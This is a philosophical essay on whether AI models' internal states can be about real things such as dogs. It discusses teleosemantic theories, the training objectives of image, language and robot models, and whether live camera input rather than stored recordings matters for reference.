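Human and model captions also differ in how mistakes spread. If a few people write "dog" under photographs of foxes, most other captions will still be right. But if one captioning model always mistakes foxes in snow for dogs, adding more of its captions won't correct the error.

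## What training must add to a causal link

A captioning program that calls a fox in the snow a dog has made a mistake only if its internal state for such pictures is about dogs. If the state were about both dogs and foxes in the snow, the program would be right. Dogs and foxes both cause the state, so its causes alone don't determine what it is about. According to the claim about use, training on archived pictures doesn't determine this either.

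### Too many causes

Fire causes smoke, but smoke isn't about fire in the way a thought or a sentence can be. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that every effect carries information about its cause, so if that were enough for representation, nearly everything would represent something. Smoke also can't be wrong. If someone sees vapour from a fog machine drifting out of a theatre and calls the fire brigade, only the caller has made a mistake.

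The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains the problem of error with the example of Joan, who glimpses a small fox and believes there is a cat. On the crudest causal theory, her belief is about whatever causes beliefs of that type. Since a fox caused this one, the belief means "there is a cat or a small fox", which is true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

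A second problem, called the distality problem, is that a chain of causes connects a thing to a model's internal state. When a model processes a photo of a dog, the dog, the light, the camera and the image file all help cause that state. A theory has to explain why the state is about the dog and not about the light or the pixel values.

Each problem looks manageable on its own. Suppose a model processes photographs of 1,000 dogs, 500 foxes and many other things. It enters a state, D, for 900 of the dogs, 50 of the foxes and nothing else. It enters D exactly when the picture contains a certain pattern of pixel values.

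| What D might be about | Probability of this, given D | Probability of D, given this |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | 95% | 90% |
| A dog or a fox | 100% | 63% |
| The pixel pattern | 100% | 100% |

One could say that D is about whatever is most probable when D occurs. This favours "a dog or a fox" over "a dog", because adding an alternative never makes a claim less probable. One could instead say that D is about whatever makes D most probable. This favours "a dog" over "a dog or a fox", so D can count as an error when a fox causes it. But it favours the pixel pattern over both, since a dog affects D only through the pattern.

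Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, checked eight basic theories of this kind and 240 combinations of them. Some could handle the disjunction problem and others the distality problem, but none could handle both. The result applies only to theories that rely solely on causes and probabilities.

Fodor tried to solve the disjunction problem by asking which causal links depend on which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates this idea to 1987. Roughly, foxes make people say "dog" only because dogs do, whereas dogs would make them say it even if foxes didn't. But when applied to D, this test seems to pick out the pixel pattern again, because dogs produce D only by producing the pattern.

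### What a state is for

Many philosophers have therefore added a fact about history to the causal link. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept the ancestors of today's animals alive. In 1991, Karen Neander defined a trait's function as whatever earlier traits of its type did that helped their owners reproduce and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind it. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping, so we can say that it is failing. Similarly, an internal state might have the function of carrying information about dogs, in which case it fails at that function if a fox sets it off.

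This leaves room for error, but it doesn't immediately tell us which link in the causal chain a signal represents. Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them toward magnetic north, which also takes them down into mud with little oxygen, where they can survive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets may have wrongly indicated low-oxygen mud, or correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Selection favoured indicating both, since the magnets indicate the mud by indicating the field.

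Dretske's solution in 1986 was to require learning. If an animal can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, its state doesn't correspond to any fixed list of nearer signals. Training a model on several kinds of input could let one state respond to a photograph of a dog, a bark and the word "dog". But the model's ways to detect a dog are fixed once training ends, however many there are, so it may not meet Dretske's requirement. Philosophers also dispute whether his solution works even for animals.

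Ruth Millikan explains what a state means by looking at the part of the system that uses it. A frog's eyes and brain produce a signal when something small, dark and moving comes near, and the signal makes the frog shoot out its tongue. In the past, this response fed frogs only when the signal coincided with food. So for Millikan the signal means that there is frog food at that place and time. It isn't about the light reflected from a fly, because that light never fed a frog.

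Neander determines what a signal is about from the function of the part that produces it. On her account, the frog's visual system has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things, so its signal is about such things, and responding to a pellet that fits the description isn't a visual error. She argues that the signal is about the thing rather than the light because the eye responds to light as a means of responding to the thing, not the reverse.

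Nicholas Shea asks what tasks evolution or learning has made a system good at, and which information in its internal states explains its success at them. His account is the easiest of the three to apply to a model because he counts learning from feedback as a source of functions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their two conditions from this tradition. The first is that a state has an informational link to a thing. The second, the selection condition, is that a history of selection gave the state the function of carrying that information. They also expect the system to use the information, as the frog does.

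Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a strange consequence of the selection condition. Suppose an untrained model's random starting settings happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. The two would give the same answers to every question, but the untrained model's states would be about nothing, because no training had selected them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that without a history of selection, there is no basis for calling some of its answers successes and others failures. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes a looser view, on which a system's states can be about things if we can predict the system well by treating them as optimised to match the world. The untrained model's states could meet that condition.

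The two conditions help explain why Coelho Mollo and Millière consider images neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Images aren't necessary because people connect text to the world, and training can select states for carrying information that arrived through text. They aren't sufficient because a picture's causal link to a dog meets only the first condition. In a blog post, they write that a model with pixel input still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. Pictures may still help, depending on the training.

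### What five kinds of training reward

A frog that strikes at the wrong thing goes hungry, so its feedback depends on what is actually there as well as on what its eyes register. A model trained on pictures of dogs gets no such feedback from dogs. Software scores the model's output by comparing it with something else, usually another part of the training data. We can test what the score depends on by considering cases in which the training data don't match the scene they record.

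| Task in training | What the software compares the output with | Answer it rewards if the archive is wrong about the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in missing patches | the original picture | the one that matches the picture |
| Match captions | the text found with the picture | the one that matches the caption |
| Predict the next token | the text in the archive | the one that matches the text |
| Satisfy human raters about accuracy | the raters' choices | the one the raters believe |
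| Answer questions about images | an answer key | the one in the key, which may itself come from measuring the scene |

In 2021 Kaiming He and colleagues hid three quarters of the patches in each picture and trained a network to fill in their pixel values. The loss was the average squared error over the n hidden values:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the value in the picture and x̂ᵢ is the network's prediction. Suppose the picture is the 100x photograph of the egret, in which the phone's software invented the yellow eye, and the hidden patch contains that eye. The network does best by predicting a yellow eye, even if the real bird had lost that eye. The scene affects the network's success only through its effect on the picture.

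Contrastive training moves a model's representation of a photograph toward its representation of the caption, even when the photograph shows a fox and the caption says "My dog". This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP's states refer to things. Perhaps a state is about something odd, such as pictures that people tend to caption with "dog". In their blog post, they take seriously the possibility that models have contents that don't match human concepts.

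In the case of dogs, however, one could argue that training kept a state linking pictures of dogs with the word "dog" because the state carried information about dogs. When a family photographs its dog Rex and writes about his birthday, Rex affects the picture through the camera and the caption through what the family sees. Such pictures and the word "dog" occur together in the archive largely because dogs cause both. The argument is weaker if whoever wrote the caption had only the picture to go on, as a captioning program does, because the picture is then enough to explain the match.

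Next-token prediction seems to have the same limitation, since a model trained on text that falsely says Peano proved arithmetic incomplete is rewarded for repeating it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, tentatively, that next-token prediction can sometimes select for states that track the world, because there are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations. If people can describe each of 100 situations in the same 1,000 ways, a model could memorise 100,000 descriptions, or it could learn the 100 situations and the 1,000 ways of describing them, which is 1,100 things. Training favours the more compact solution, which includes states that keep track of the situation.

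Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the model's internal states recorded whether each square was empty, held a piece of the player about to move, or held an opponent's piece. When they changed the record of a piece from "yours" to "mine", the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. So the model used the record, which meets the requirement that a system use its information.

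Coelho Mollo and Millière caution that games have fixed rules and a small set of possible situations, unlike most of what people write about. Software also generated many of the training games at random, so there was often no physical board for the model's states to be about. The experiment is good evidence that training to predict data can select for states that track how the data arose, but weaker evidence that it can select for states about physical things such as dogs.

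If economy can do this for text, it should be able to do it for pictures too. A network that fills in missing patches in millions of photographs might benefit from tracking surfaces, light and distance. Economy might also work for captions, though CLIP's task of matching images with captions often allows shortcuts. In 2023 Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that such models were poor at telling "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". Few other captions in a batch mention both horses and grass, so a model can usually find the right caption without working out which is eating which.

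Coelho Mollo and Millière rely most on human feedback. Raters compare two answers to a question and choose the more accurate one. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to lower this loss:

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b)) ] )

Here a is the answer the rater chose and b is the other. π is the probability the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The loss falls as a becomes more probable relative to b.

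The formula has no term for dogs or chocolate. The fact that chocolate poisons dogs matters only because it influenced the rater's choice. But if raters reliably choose the truth, training keeps states that carry information about what poisons dogs, because those states help the model produce the chosen answers. Occasional mistakes by raters don't change this, just as an occasional pellet doesn't change what a frog's signal is for. But if nearly all raters believed that chocolate was safe for dogs, training would select for the false answer.

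Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that feedback is a relatively marginal addition to training, and that it would be odd if it made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that meaning and ability are separate, since simple organisms have states that are about things and an impressive system might have none.

The last method rewards a vision-language model when its answer to a question about an image matches an answer key. What this selects for depends on how the key was made. If an annotator counted the dogs in a photograph, the key depends on the scene only through the photograph. But a key can have its own link to the scene. In 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported a system for reading mammograms. They used biopsies, not just doctors' opinions of the images, to establish which women had cancer. Ryan Poplin and colleagues had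 earlier trained a network to identify a person's sex from photographs of the retina, which eye doctors didn't know how to do. The correct answers came from patients' records.

These two systems learned from labels, but rewards based on the same facts would have a similar effect. A tumour affects the mammogram through X-rays and the label through a biopsy. If harmless tissue produces the same pattern and the system calls it a tumour, the system is wrong even if every radiologist would agree with it. Here training does seem to preserve a state because that state carries information about something beyond the picture. So the claim about use is too strong if it covers all training on archived images. It remains plausible for methods that score a model only against the picture or a caption based on it.

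Even with a good answer key, training may not make a network track the intended state. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumonia could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from. The network was scored on whether patients had pneumonia, but pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than another, so recognising the hospital helped it score well. Its accuracy often fell on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data.

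### Looking for scenes inside models

If training favours economical solutions, the internal states of networks trained on flat pictures might carry information about three-dimensional scenes. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small program trained to read it from those states. They keep the network's settings fixed, train the probe on pictures with known distances to every visible surface, and test it on new pictures. A good result could reflect the probe's own learning rather than the network's, so it helps to compare networks using the same kind of probe.

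In 2024 Mohamed El Banani and colleagues did this for many picture networks. Probes recovered the depth and tilt of surfaces well from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, which had learned without captions. They did much worse with CLIP, which had learned from captions. This fits the fact that captions seldom mention how far away things are or which way they face. The researchers also tested whether networks gave matching states to the same point on an object in two photographs. The states matched well when the camera had moved a little between photographs, but much less well when it had moved far. The networks seemed to have information about the surfaces visible in each picture, but no stable record of the whole object.

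In 2023, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg found that a simple probe could recover depth from the internal states of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, early in the process, when the unfinished picture still looked like static to people. When they altered the states that recorded where the foreground object was, the object moved in the finished picture, so the model was using the information, as Othello-GPT did.

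Both results count against the idea that these networks register only surface patterns such as fur texture, but neither shows that any state is about a particular dog or street. Chen and colleagues probed generated pictures, which had no real scene behind them, so they used another program's depth estimates as the correct answers. But the generator had learned from many real photographs. Someone who thinks pictures connect models to real things can say that the generator's states have the function of carrying information about the layout of real scenes, and now occur without one, as a frog's signal can occur without a fly.

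### Answering without the picture

A vision-language model may have information about a scene and still not use it. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture and a sentence with a word missing, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". In this picture the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball. Given only the sentence, a model may guess "volleyball". The researchers divided the cases where the text-only guess was wrong into those where the model kept its wrong word after receiving the picture and those where it corrected it. They also asked the model simpler questions about the same picture.

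These are the average percentages of correct answers for four models.

| Question | Correct answer | Model kept its wrong word | Model corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is soccer being played? | yes | 82% | 92% |
| Are the women playing soccer? Are the men playing volleyball? | yes | 84% | 94% |
| Are the women playing volleyball? Are the men playing soccer? | no | 24% | 58% |

Even when the models kept the wrong word, they could usually confirm that the women were playing soccer. They mainly had trouble rejecting the false alternative. Some of the drop may come from a tendency to answer "yes", which was correct for the first two kinds of question but not the third. That tendency alone wouldn't explain why the models did better on the third kind when they had corrected themselves.

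Fang and colleagues also measured how strongly each model preferred its guess before it received the picture:

p = P(guess) / [ P(guess) + P(right word) ]

If a model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.6 and "soccer" 0.1, p is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Across 2,839 items, all five models tested were correct less often when p was higher. Four of the five were correct more often when the sentence already mentioned more of the relevant things in the picture.

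Strong expectations can also make models fail at simple counting. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, such as by giving an animal an extra leg or a well-known sports logo a fourth stripe. The leading commercial models they tested answered only about 17 per cent of the counting questions correctly, and most of the wrong answers were the usual number. Those models are now old, and the ones Fang and colleagues used were small, so neither result is a good guide to what the best current systems can do.

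If a model says that a dog pictured with five legs has four, the error doesn't show that its words lack reference. People also misread what is in front of them when they expect something else, and "four" is a mistake only if it is about the legs. Such errors matter more for what they suggest about training. In 2017 Yash Goyal and colleagues reported that in a popular set of questions about images, "tennis" was the right answer to 41 per cent of those beginning "What sport is". A model could earn many of the rewards for such questions without using the pictures, so training puts little pressure on it to keep states that carry information from them. To fix this, the researchers paired each question with two similar pictures that had different answers, which meant the words alone were no longer enough to answer it.

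### Borrowed functions

Cojocariu grants that training involves real selection, but denies that it is the kind that made these theories persuasive. A frog's fly detector evolved because frogs that missed flies starved, whereas a language model's states survive because they help produce suitable language. He thinks human feedback doesn't change this, because a rater judges a text by her own beliefs and the model receives only a score. He concludes that the model's selection history "borrows its world-connection" from the rater.

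He also distinguishes causal ancestry from coupling. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves. A language model's states trace back to real fires through the people who wrote about them, but they don't change when a fire goes out. In his example, settlers on Mars bring a model trained on Earth. They soon use "outside" differently, because going outside is now deadly, but the model keeps suggesting that they step out for fresh air. He thinks cameras don't help, because the connection depends on a series of encounters that an organism cares about, and training on large batches of pictures doesn't provide one.

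The Mars example is a weaker objection than it looks. The model's advice would be terrible because it is about going outside. An aunt on Earth who hadn't heard about the move might give the same advice in a letter, and her words would still refer to fresh air. The objection about coupling is also weaker for a model processing a new photograph, because the model's state would probably have been different if a cat had been in front of the camera instead of a dog.

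Cojocariu's point about raters is stronger, but it doesn't cover every kind of training. The label on a mammogram may depend on a biopsy rather than on whether a rater approved of the system's wording. Borrowing a standard also doesn't obviously prevent a state from being about things. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, yet the brain states that track sheep are about sheep. Cojocariu could answer that the dog was already an animal with needs of its own, which a model isn't. The disagreement is then about whether a system must have something at stake before its states can refer.

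A model could also be said to borrow its intentionality from its developers, who chose the archive, the objective and when to stop training for their own purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory that explains original intentionality through functions would be circular if those functions depended on anyone's intentions. Wojciech Kryszak makes a similar complaint in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post. He asks how a language model differs from the controller in a heating system, which engineers also tune until its internal states guide the system well.

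One reply is that developers choose the objective but not the states. Nobody at OpenAI decided which of CLIP's internal states should respond to dogs, and in most cases nobody knew those states existed until later. The training calculations and the data determined which states remained. A supporter of the theory could also accept that the controller's states represent temperature in a very modest way, since these theories were never meant to show that a system understands anything.

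*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) accepts the role of human purposes but drops the training history. It proposes that a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a part's function is whatever it contributes to that, even if nobody knows about the part. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but forming the plates was still the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted. A part can also fail to make its contribution, so the account allows for error.

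This means conceding that the function is borrowed and that what a state is about depends on the network's job, as with Dennett's coin detector in Panama. Suppose an animal shelter uses CLIP to find stray dogs in pictures from roadside cameras. The state that helps CLIP find them has the function of carrying information about dogs, so a fox that sets it off causes an error, whatever any caption said. If a picture agency uses the same network to guess which photographs people would label "dog", the fox may not be an error.

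## Live sensor input and stored recordings

The animal shelter's roadside cameras send CLIP pictures of dogs that may still be there, so someone can drive out and fetch them. Many of the photographs CLIP learned from are over ten years old, and some of the dogs in them must have died. *Live input* is sensor data that reaches a system while the scene can still be sensed again or acted on. People who doubt that stored photographs can connect a model to dogs often expect a live camera to do better. It is hard to tell whether they are right, because live input differs from stored recordings in several ways at once.

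### Three contrasts

Input can be immediate or delayed. It can also be passive or active, where "active" means that the system's actions change the scene or what its sensors pick up. Finally, input can arrive during training, when it changes the system's parameters, or during use, when developers usually keep the parameters fixed. Real systems exist for all eight combinations.

| | During training | During use |
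|---|---|---|
| Immediate, passive | MIT's traffic-monitoring software (1999), which updates its model of the empty street with every frame | An assistant that describes what a phone's camera shows |
| Immediate, active | A four-legged robot that learned to walk in about an hour (DayDreamer, 2022) | A robot folding shirts |
| Delayed, passive | CLIP, learning from web photographs | Software that reads last week's mammograms |
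| Delayed, active | Robots that practise and later retrain on records of the practice (π*0.6, 2025) | A vision-language model that planned two drives for a Mars rover from pictures taken from orbit (2025) |

Some of these cases are borderline. The walking robot stored its experiences and replayed them repeatedly, so part of its input was minutes old. The assistant's input becomes active if it asks its user to turn a mug around. Searle's imagined robot has a camera and moving limbs, so its input during use is immediate and active, but Searle does not specify whether it learns anything from that input.

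### The same feed after ten years

A thought experiment can isolate the effect of delay. A fixed camera at a park gate sends its feed to three identical copies of a trained program. One copy receives each frame after a second, another after a day and the last after ten years. When a frame shows a dog, all three do the same calculations on it and end up in the same state. Light from the dog formed the frame that each copy receives, so if the first copy's state is about dogs, it is hard to see why the others' states wouldn't be.

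The delayed copies do have less information about the present. If dogs stay in view for 20 minutes on average, and are as likely to leave at one moment as at any other, the probability that a dog hasn't left t minutes after the exposure is

P(still there) = e^(−t/20).

This gives 99.9 per cent after a second, 37 per cent after 20 minutes and practically zero after a day. The frame's information about the gate at the moment of exposure does not change.

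How much a delay matters depends on how fast the scene changes and what the system has to do. A picture of a lightning flash is out of date within a second, but a picture of a mountain is still a good guide after ten years. Soviet operators steered a rover on the Moon in 1970 even though radio signals take about 2.6 seconds to get there and back. The same delay would be too long for a robot trying to catch a glass falling from a metre up, because the glass lands in less than half a second.

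Starlight suggests that a system doesn't need to be able to do anything about the dog in order to refer to it. The light that reaches us from Polaris left the star more than 400 years ago. Nobody can affect the star as it was then, yet sailors have always referred to it. Anyone who thinks there must be a threshold for reference too, even a vague one like that between day and night, would have to say what else changes there.

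Astronomers can also check tonight's measurement of Polaris against tomorrow's. Similarly, the program with the ten-year delay can predict that a dog running left will be further left in the next frame, then compare its prediction with that frame. So a constant delay prevents a system from influencing what it senses, but not from following and checking it.

This also affects Cojocariu's objection that a language model's states don't change when a fire goes out. A state that registered fire in a feed delayed by ten years would change, but ten years late. It would be useless for fighting the fire, though it would depend on the fire just as closely. Cojocariu might answer that the program has nothing at stake in the fire. That would be equally true with a one-second delay, so his objection would no longer be about delay.

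### Complete recordings of a life

In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagined lifelong "sensorigraph" recordings, which would make up the most complete archive possible. A single retina, sending ten million bits a second for sixteen waking hours a day, would produce more than 500 terabytes in twenty years. Yet they thought that even a network trained on millions of such recordings would differ from a text model only in degree in how close it was to the world.

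Coelho Mollo and Millière left this thought experiment out when they revised the paper in 2025 after comments from referees. They discuss real robots instead and reach a similar conclusion. In Google's SayCan (2022), a language model broke a request into steps such as finding a sponge and picking it up, and a separate controller moved the robot. The language model learned nothing from the robot's successes and failures, so they hold that being connected to a body didn't change what its words referred to. For RT-2 (2023), Google's researchers trained the model itself to turn camera pictures and instructions into movements, which plausibly gave its internal states new functions tied to success in handling things. In the 2026 journal version, Coelho Mollo and Millière still hold that neither a body nor pictures are necessary for reference.

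The sensorigraph differs from a photo archive by more than "degree" suggests, because it also records the wearers' movements and what followed them. When a baby pushes a spoon off a table, the recording contains the push, the fall and the clatter. The network therefore receives records of actions, though not of its own. The head-camera videos that models have used to learn children's words contain much less, because they record sights and sounds but not the signals to the child's muscles.

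It may matter that somebody else performed the actions. *Sensorimotor Contingencies (2025)* rejects the idea that the mind gets its content by passively receiving input, partly on the basis of an experiment with kittens. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness, and its movements carried the other around in a small gondola. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten changed what it saw by its own steps. The walking kittens learned to put out their paws as they approached a table and to avoid an apparent drop. The carried kittens didn't, although they caught up after about two days of moving around freely.

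This is good evidence that an animal's own movement helps it learn to guide its paws by sight. It is weaker evidence about reference, because a kitten that fails to put out its paws may still see the table. The carried kitten was also worse off than the sensorigraph network in one respect, because its leg movements had nothing to do with what it saw, whereas the network's recordings pair each movement with the sights it produced.

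### Thinking about that dog

A woman who sees a dog run past can think "that dog is limping" without knowing its name or anything else that sets it apart from other dogs. Philosophers call this demonstrative thought. Gareth Evans gave an influential account of it in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982).

Evans opposed what he called the photograph model, on which a thought is about a particular thing simply because that thing caused it in the right way, just as a photograph is of whatever was in front of the camera. In one of his examples, a man sees two identical steel balls hanging from the same point and circling around it. Later he tries to think about just one of them, but everything he remembers about one is also true of the other. Evans held that the man can't do this, because thinking about an object requires knowing which object it is.

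While the man is still watching, he can follow one ball with his eyes. Evans held that demonstrative thought depends on a continuing information link like this, which makes the thinker's judgements responsive to changes in the object. He also required that the thinker be able to work out where the object is, which resembles Cohen and Meskin's condition for seeing. In one of his examples, someone on a ship operates a submarine by remote control, using its television camera and digging equipment. The operator may get so absorbed that he thinks of the seabed far below him as "here".

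Stored recordings seldom provide links like these. During training, a photograph of a brown dog changes the model's settings slightly, but that change is mixed with changes from thousands of other pictures, and the model has no way to return to that particular dog afterwards. During use, a photograph can stay in the model's input for a whole conversation, so "the dog on the left" picks out one animal. The model is then in much the same position as a woman who holds a snapshot and wonders whether the dog in it is still alive. Evans could say that both are thinking of the dog by description, as the one in this picture. If so, they can refer to a particular dog without having a demonstrative thought about it.

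A live camera does better than a stored recording because its link to the thing it shows continues. If someone points a phone at a dog and asks an assistant whether the dog is limping, later frames can change the answer. The link may still have gaps. Google's developer guidance on live video gives a rate of one frame a second, and a dog trotting at two metres a second covers two metres between frames. If two similar dogs cross paths in that time, the assistant may mix them up. Continuous tracking can work well even when objects look identical. In 1988 Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm found that people could keep track of about four or five moving crosses among other identical ones on a screen.

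So live input can help a system refer to particular things, but it is less clear that it helps with the general word "dog". General words may depend on demonstratives, but not every speaker has to point to examples. On Putnam's account, people fixed what "water" refers to partly by pointing to samples and meaning that liquid and anything of the same kind. Somebody presumably did the same for dogs long ago, and speakers today can rely on that, as Putnam did when he used "elm" without being able to pick out an elm.

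### Separating causes by acting

A system that can act can also learn things that watching doesn't reveal. Suppose a toy dog's eyes light up whenever its tail wags. The wagging tail might close a switch that lights the eyes, or the lit eyes might trigger a light sensor that starts the tail. In a large collection of videos, the toy is on in half the frames, but the tail and eyes always change between the same two frames, so the videos don't show which comes first.

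| | The tail controls the eyes | The eyes control the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with lit eyes and a wagging tail | 50% | 50% |
| Frames with only one of these | 0% | 0% |
| Frames with neither | 50% | 50% |
| If a robot holds the tail still while the eyes are lit | the eyes go dark | the eyes stay lit |

More videos of the same kind won't help, because both explanations predict the same frames. Holding the tail still shows which is right. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing from intervening. P(lit | still) is the probability that the eyes are lit when someone observes that the tail is still, and it is zero under both explanations. P(lit | do(still)) is the probability that they are lit when someone holds the tail still. It is zero if the tail controls the eyes, but one half if the eyes control the tail, because the eyes would still light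 up half the time.

The archive might also contain a video of a child grabbing the tail. The model could learn from this intervention, provided the grab didn't depend on the state of the toy. If children tend to grab the tail just as the batteries run out, the eyes will go dark whichever explanation is right. A robot can avoid this problem by grabbing the tail at random times.

Something similar can go wrong when a system learns by copying. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine gave the example of a driving program that learns from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program may learn to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. It would then fail to brake for a pedestrian when driving by itself, because the light only comes on after braking. In simulated tasks, the researchers found that a learner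 could identify the signals that mattered by trying out actions or by using an expert's answers about some cases.

An AI agent can learn how to experiment from recordings. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained simulated agents only to imitate recordings of an expert who tested what caused what before pursuing a goal. The agents could then run such tests themselves and use causal links that had never appeared in their training data. They still needed live input to find the answer in a new situation.

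Acting can also help settle whether a state is about a thing or only about the pattern of pixels it produces. A mug and a life-size poster of a mug can look the same to a fixed camera. If training rewards a robot for picking up mugs, a state that registers only the pattern will lead the robot to fail when it faces the poster. The robot will do better with a state that registers the mug itself, perhaps with the help of a second view or a touch sensor. This training therefore rewards separating the mug from its appearance more directly than a task like filling in missing patches does.

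### Robots trained on video and demonstrations

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) suggests that a model trained on enough video may need little recorded action. Meta trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip so that the network learned to predict the embeddings of the missing parts. It then kept this network fixed and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The second network learned to predict how the embedding of a scene would change after a given movement.

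To use the robot, someone gives it a picture of the result they want, such as a cup in a new position. The software considers many sequences of movements and looks for the sequence a₁, …, a_T that makes this difference smallest:

E = | F(z, a₁, …, a_T) − z* |

Here z is the embedding of the current camera frame, z* is the embedding of the goal picture, and F is the network's prediction. The bars mean that the software adds up the differences between the entries of the two embeddings, ignoring their signs. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new frame and plans again.

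Meta tested the model on a robot arm in two laboratories that had not supplied any of the training data. The arm reached the right position every time. It grasped a cup in 65 per cent of attempts and a box in 25 per cent. When given pictures of intermediate goals, it moved a cup to a new place in 80 per cent of attempts and a box in 65 per cent. Performance depended on the camera's position, and the researchers tried several before finding one that worked well.

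The robot recordings had no labels showing which attempts succeeded, so V-JEPA 2 learned the effects of movements without any reward for achieving a goal. Live input mattered mainly during operation, when the model could use each new frame to correct the plan.

Most robot models learn more directly from people. To train Gemini Robotics (2025), Google spent a year collecting thousands of hours of demonstrations from people operating two-armed robots remotely. The system takes about a quarter of a second to respond to a new camera image and sends the robot 50 commands a second. With at most 100 further demonstrations per task, it succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on seven of eight new short tasks.

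The company Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model (2024) on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, starting from a vision-language model already trained on web data. The next version, π0.5 (2025), could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it hadn't been trained in. Only about 400 hours of its data came from mobile robots doing household work. In the first stage of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and captioned web pictures.

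In a blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière call Gemini Robotics and the π models the most interesting recent cases. They think training preserves at least some of these models' states because those states help the models choose actions with the right results.

### Learning from stored logs

One objection is that these robots also learn from stored recordings. An operator folds a shirt, a computer stores the camera images and arm movements, and the model trains on them weeks later. By then the shirt has been put away, just as the dog in a web photograph may have left the park. If stored recordings can't connect a model to the things they depict, robot recordings can't either.

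The usual reply is that success in action shapes what a robot learns. For models that learn only by imitation, it does so indirectly. Training compares the model's predicted movement with the operator's recorded one, so a movement scores well if it matches, whether or not it would have folded the shirt. But operators mostly succeed, and they do so by moving their hands to where the shirt is. A state that carries information about the shirt's position therefore helps the model match their movements. This resembles training on human ratings, where the world affects the score through a person's judgement. Cojocariu could say that the model's standard of success comes from the operator.

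The reply works better for π*0.6, which Physical Intelligence released in November 2025. This model also learned from its own attempts at tasks such as making espresso and assembling boxes. People recorded whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes stepped in to correct the robot. Each attempt lost one point per time step, with a large extra penalty if it failed. Another network learned to estimate from the camera pictures how many steps remained before success.

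If the estimate is 100 steps at one moment and 80 steps ten steps later, the robot has gained 20 steps' worth of progress in ten, so its movements were better than expected by

100 − (10 + 80) = 10 steps.

Training marks such movements as good, and the model learns to make more of them. Physical Intelligence reported that on some of the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

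All of this learning used stored logs, since the robots practised first and the company retrained the model afterwards. But the logs contained the model's own mistakes. If the model had mistaken a shadow for the handle of the espresso machine, the robot would have grasped at empty air, and the recorded failure would have counted against the state that led to it. After retraining, the model would have behaved differently, and the next log would have shown whether the change helped. An archive of web photographs contains no results of the model's own actions unless the developer adds them.

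Animals, like robots, seem to learn from stored experience. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that brain cells that were active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again while it slept. Later research suggests that this replay helps animals learn. If a rat can learn about a maze while asleep in its cage, the maze needn't be present at the time.

As a sceptic may point out, people still set the goal even for π*0.6, because they judge whether the coffee is good enough. But the people who labelled the attempts didn't decide where the handle was, and no change in their opinions would have let the robot grasp a shadow. On the selection condition, the robot's practice is therefore a better case for states about handles than anything in CLIP's training. It also doesn't seem to matter that the practice came so late in the model's history. Coelho Mollo and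 Millière, discussing a different example, say that even a brief period of further training could start to give a model's states functions tied to the world.

### Live cameras and fixed settings

An assistant that receives live video from a phone's camera is almost the reverse of a robot that trains on old logs. Its input during use is nearly immediate, but its parameters usually stay fixed, however often the user corrects it. If it calls a fox a dog and the user points out the mistake, the correction lasts only as long as it remains in the conversation. The company may store the conversation and train a later model on it, but that model would be learning the correction from an archive.

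On the account that Coelho Mollo and Millière defend, a live camera therefore can't give the assistant's state for dogs its function. Either training gave the state that function or the state still lacks it. But the fact that the model's settings stay fixed after training is no reason to deny that the state refers to dogs. A frog's fly detector also works long after natural selection produced it. Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, but he could still talk about a cup in front of him.

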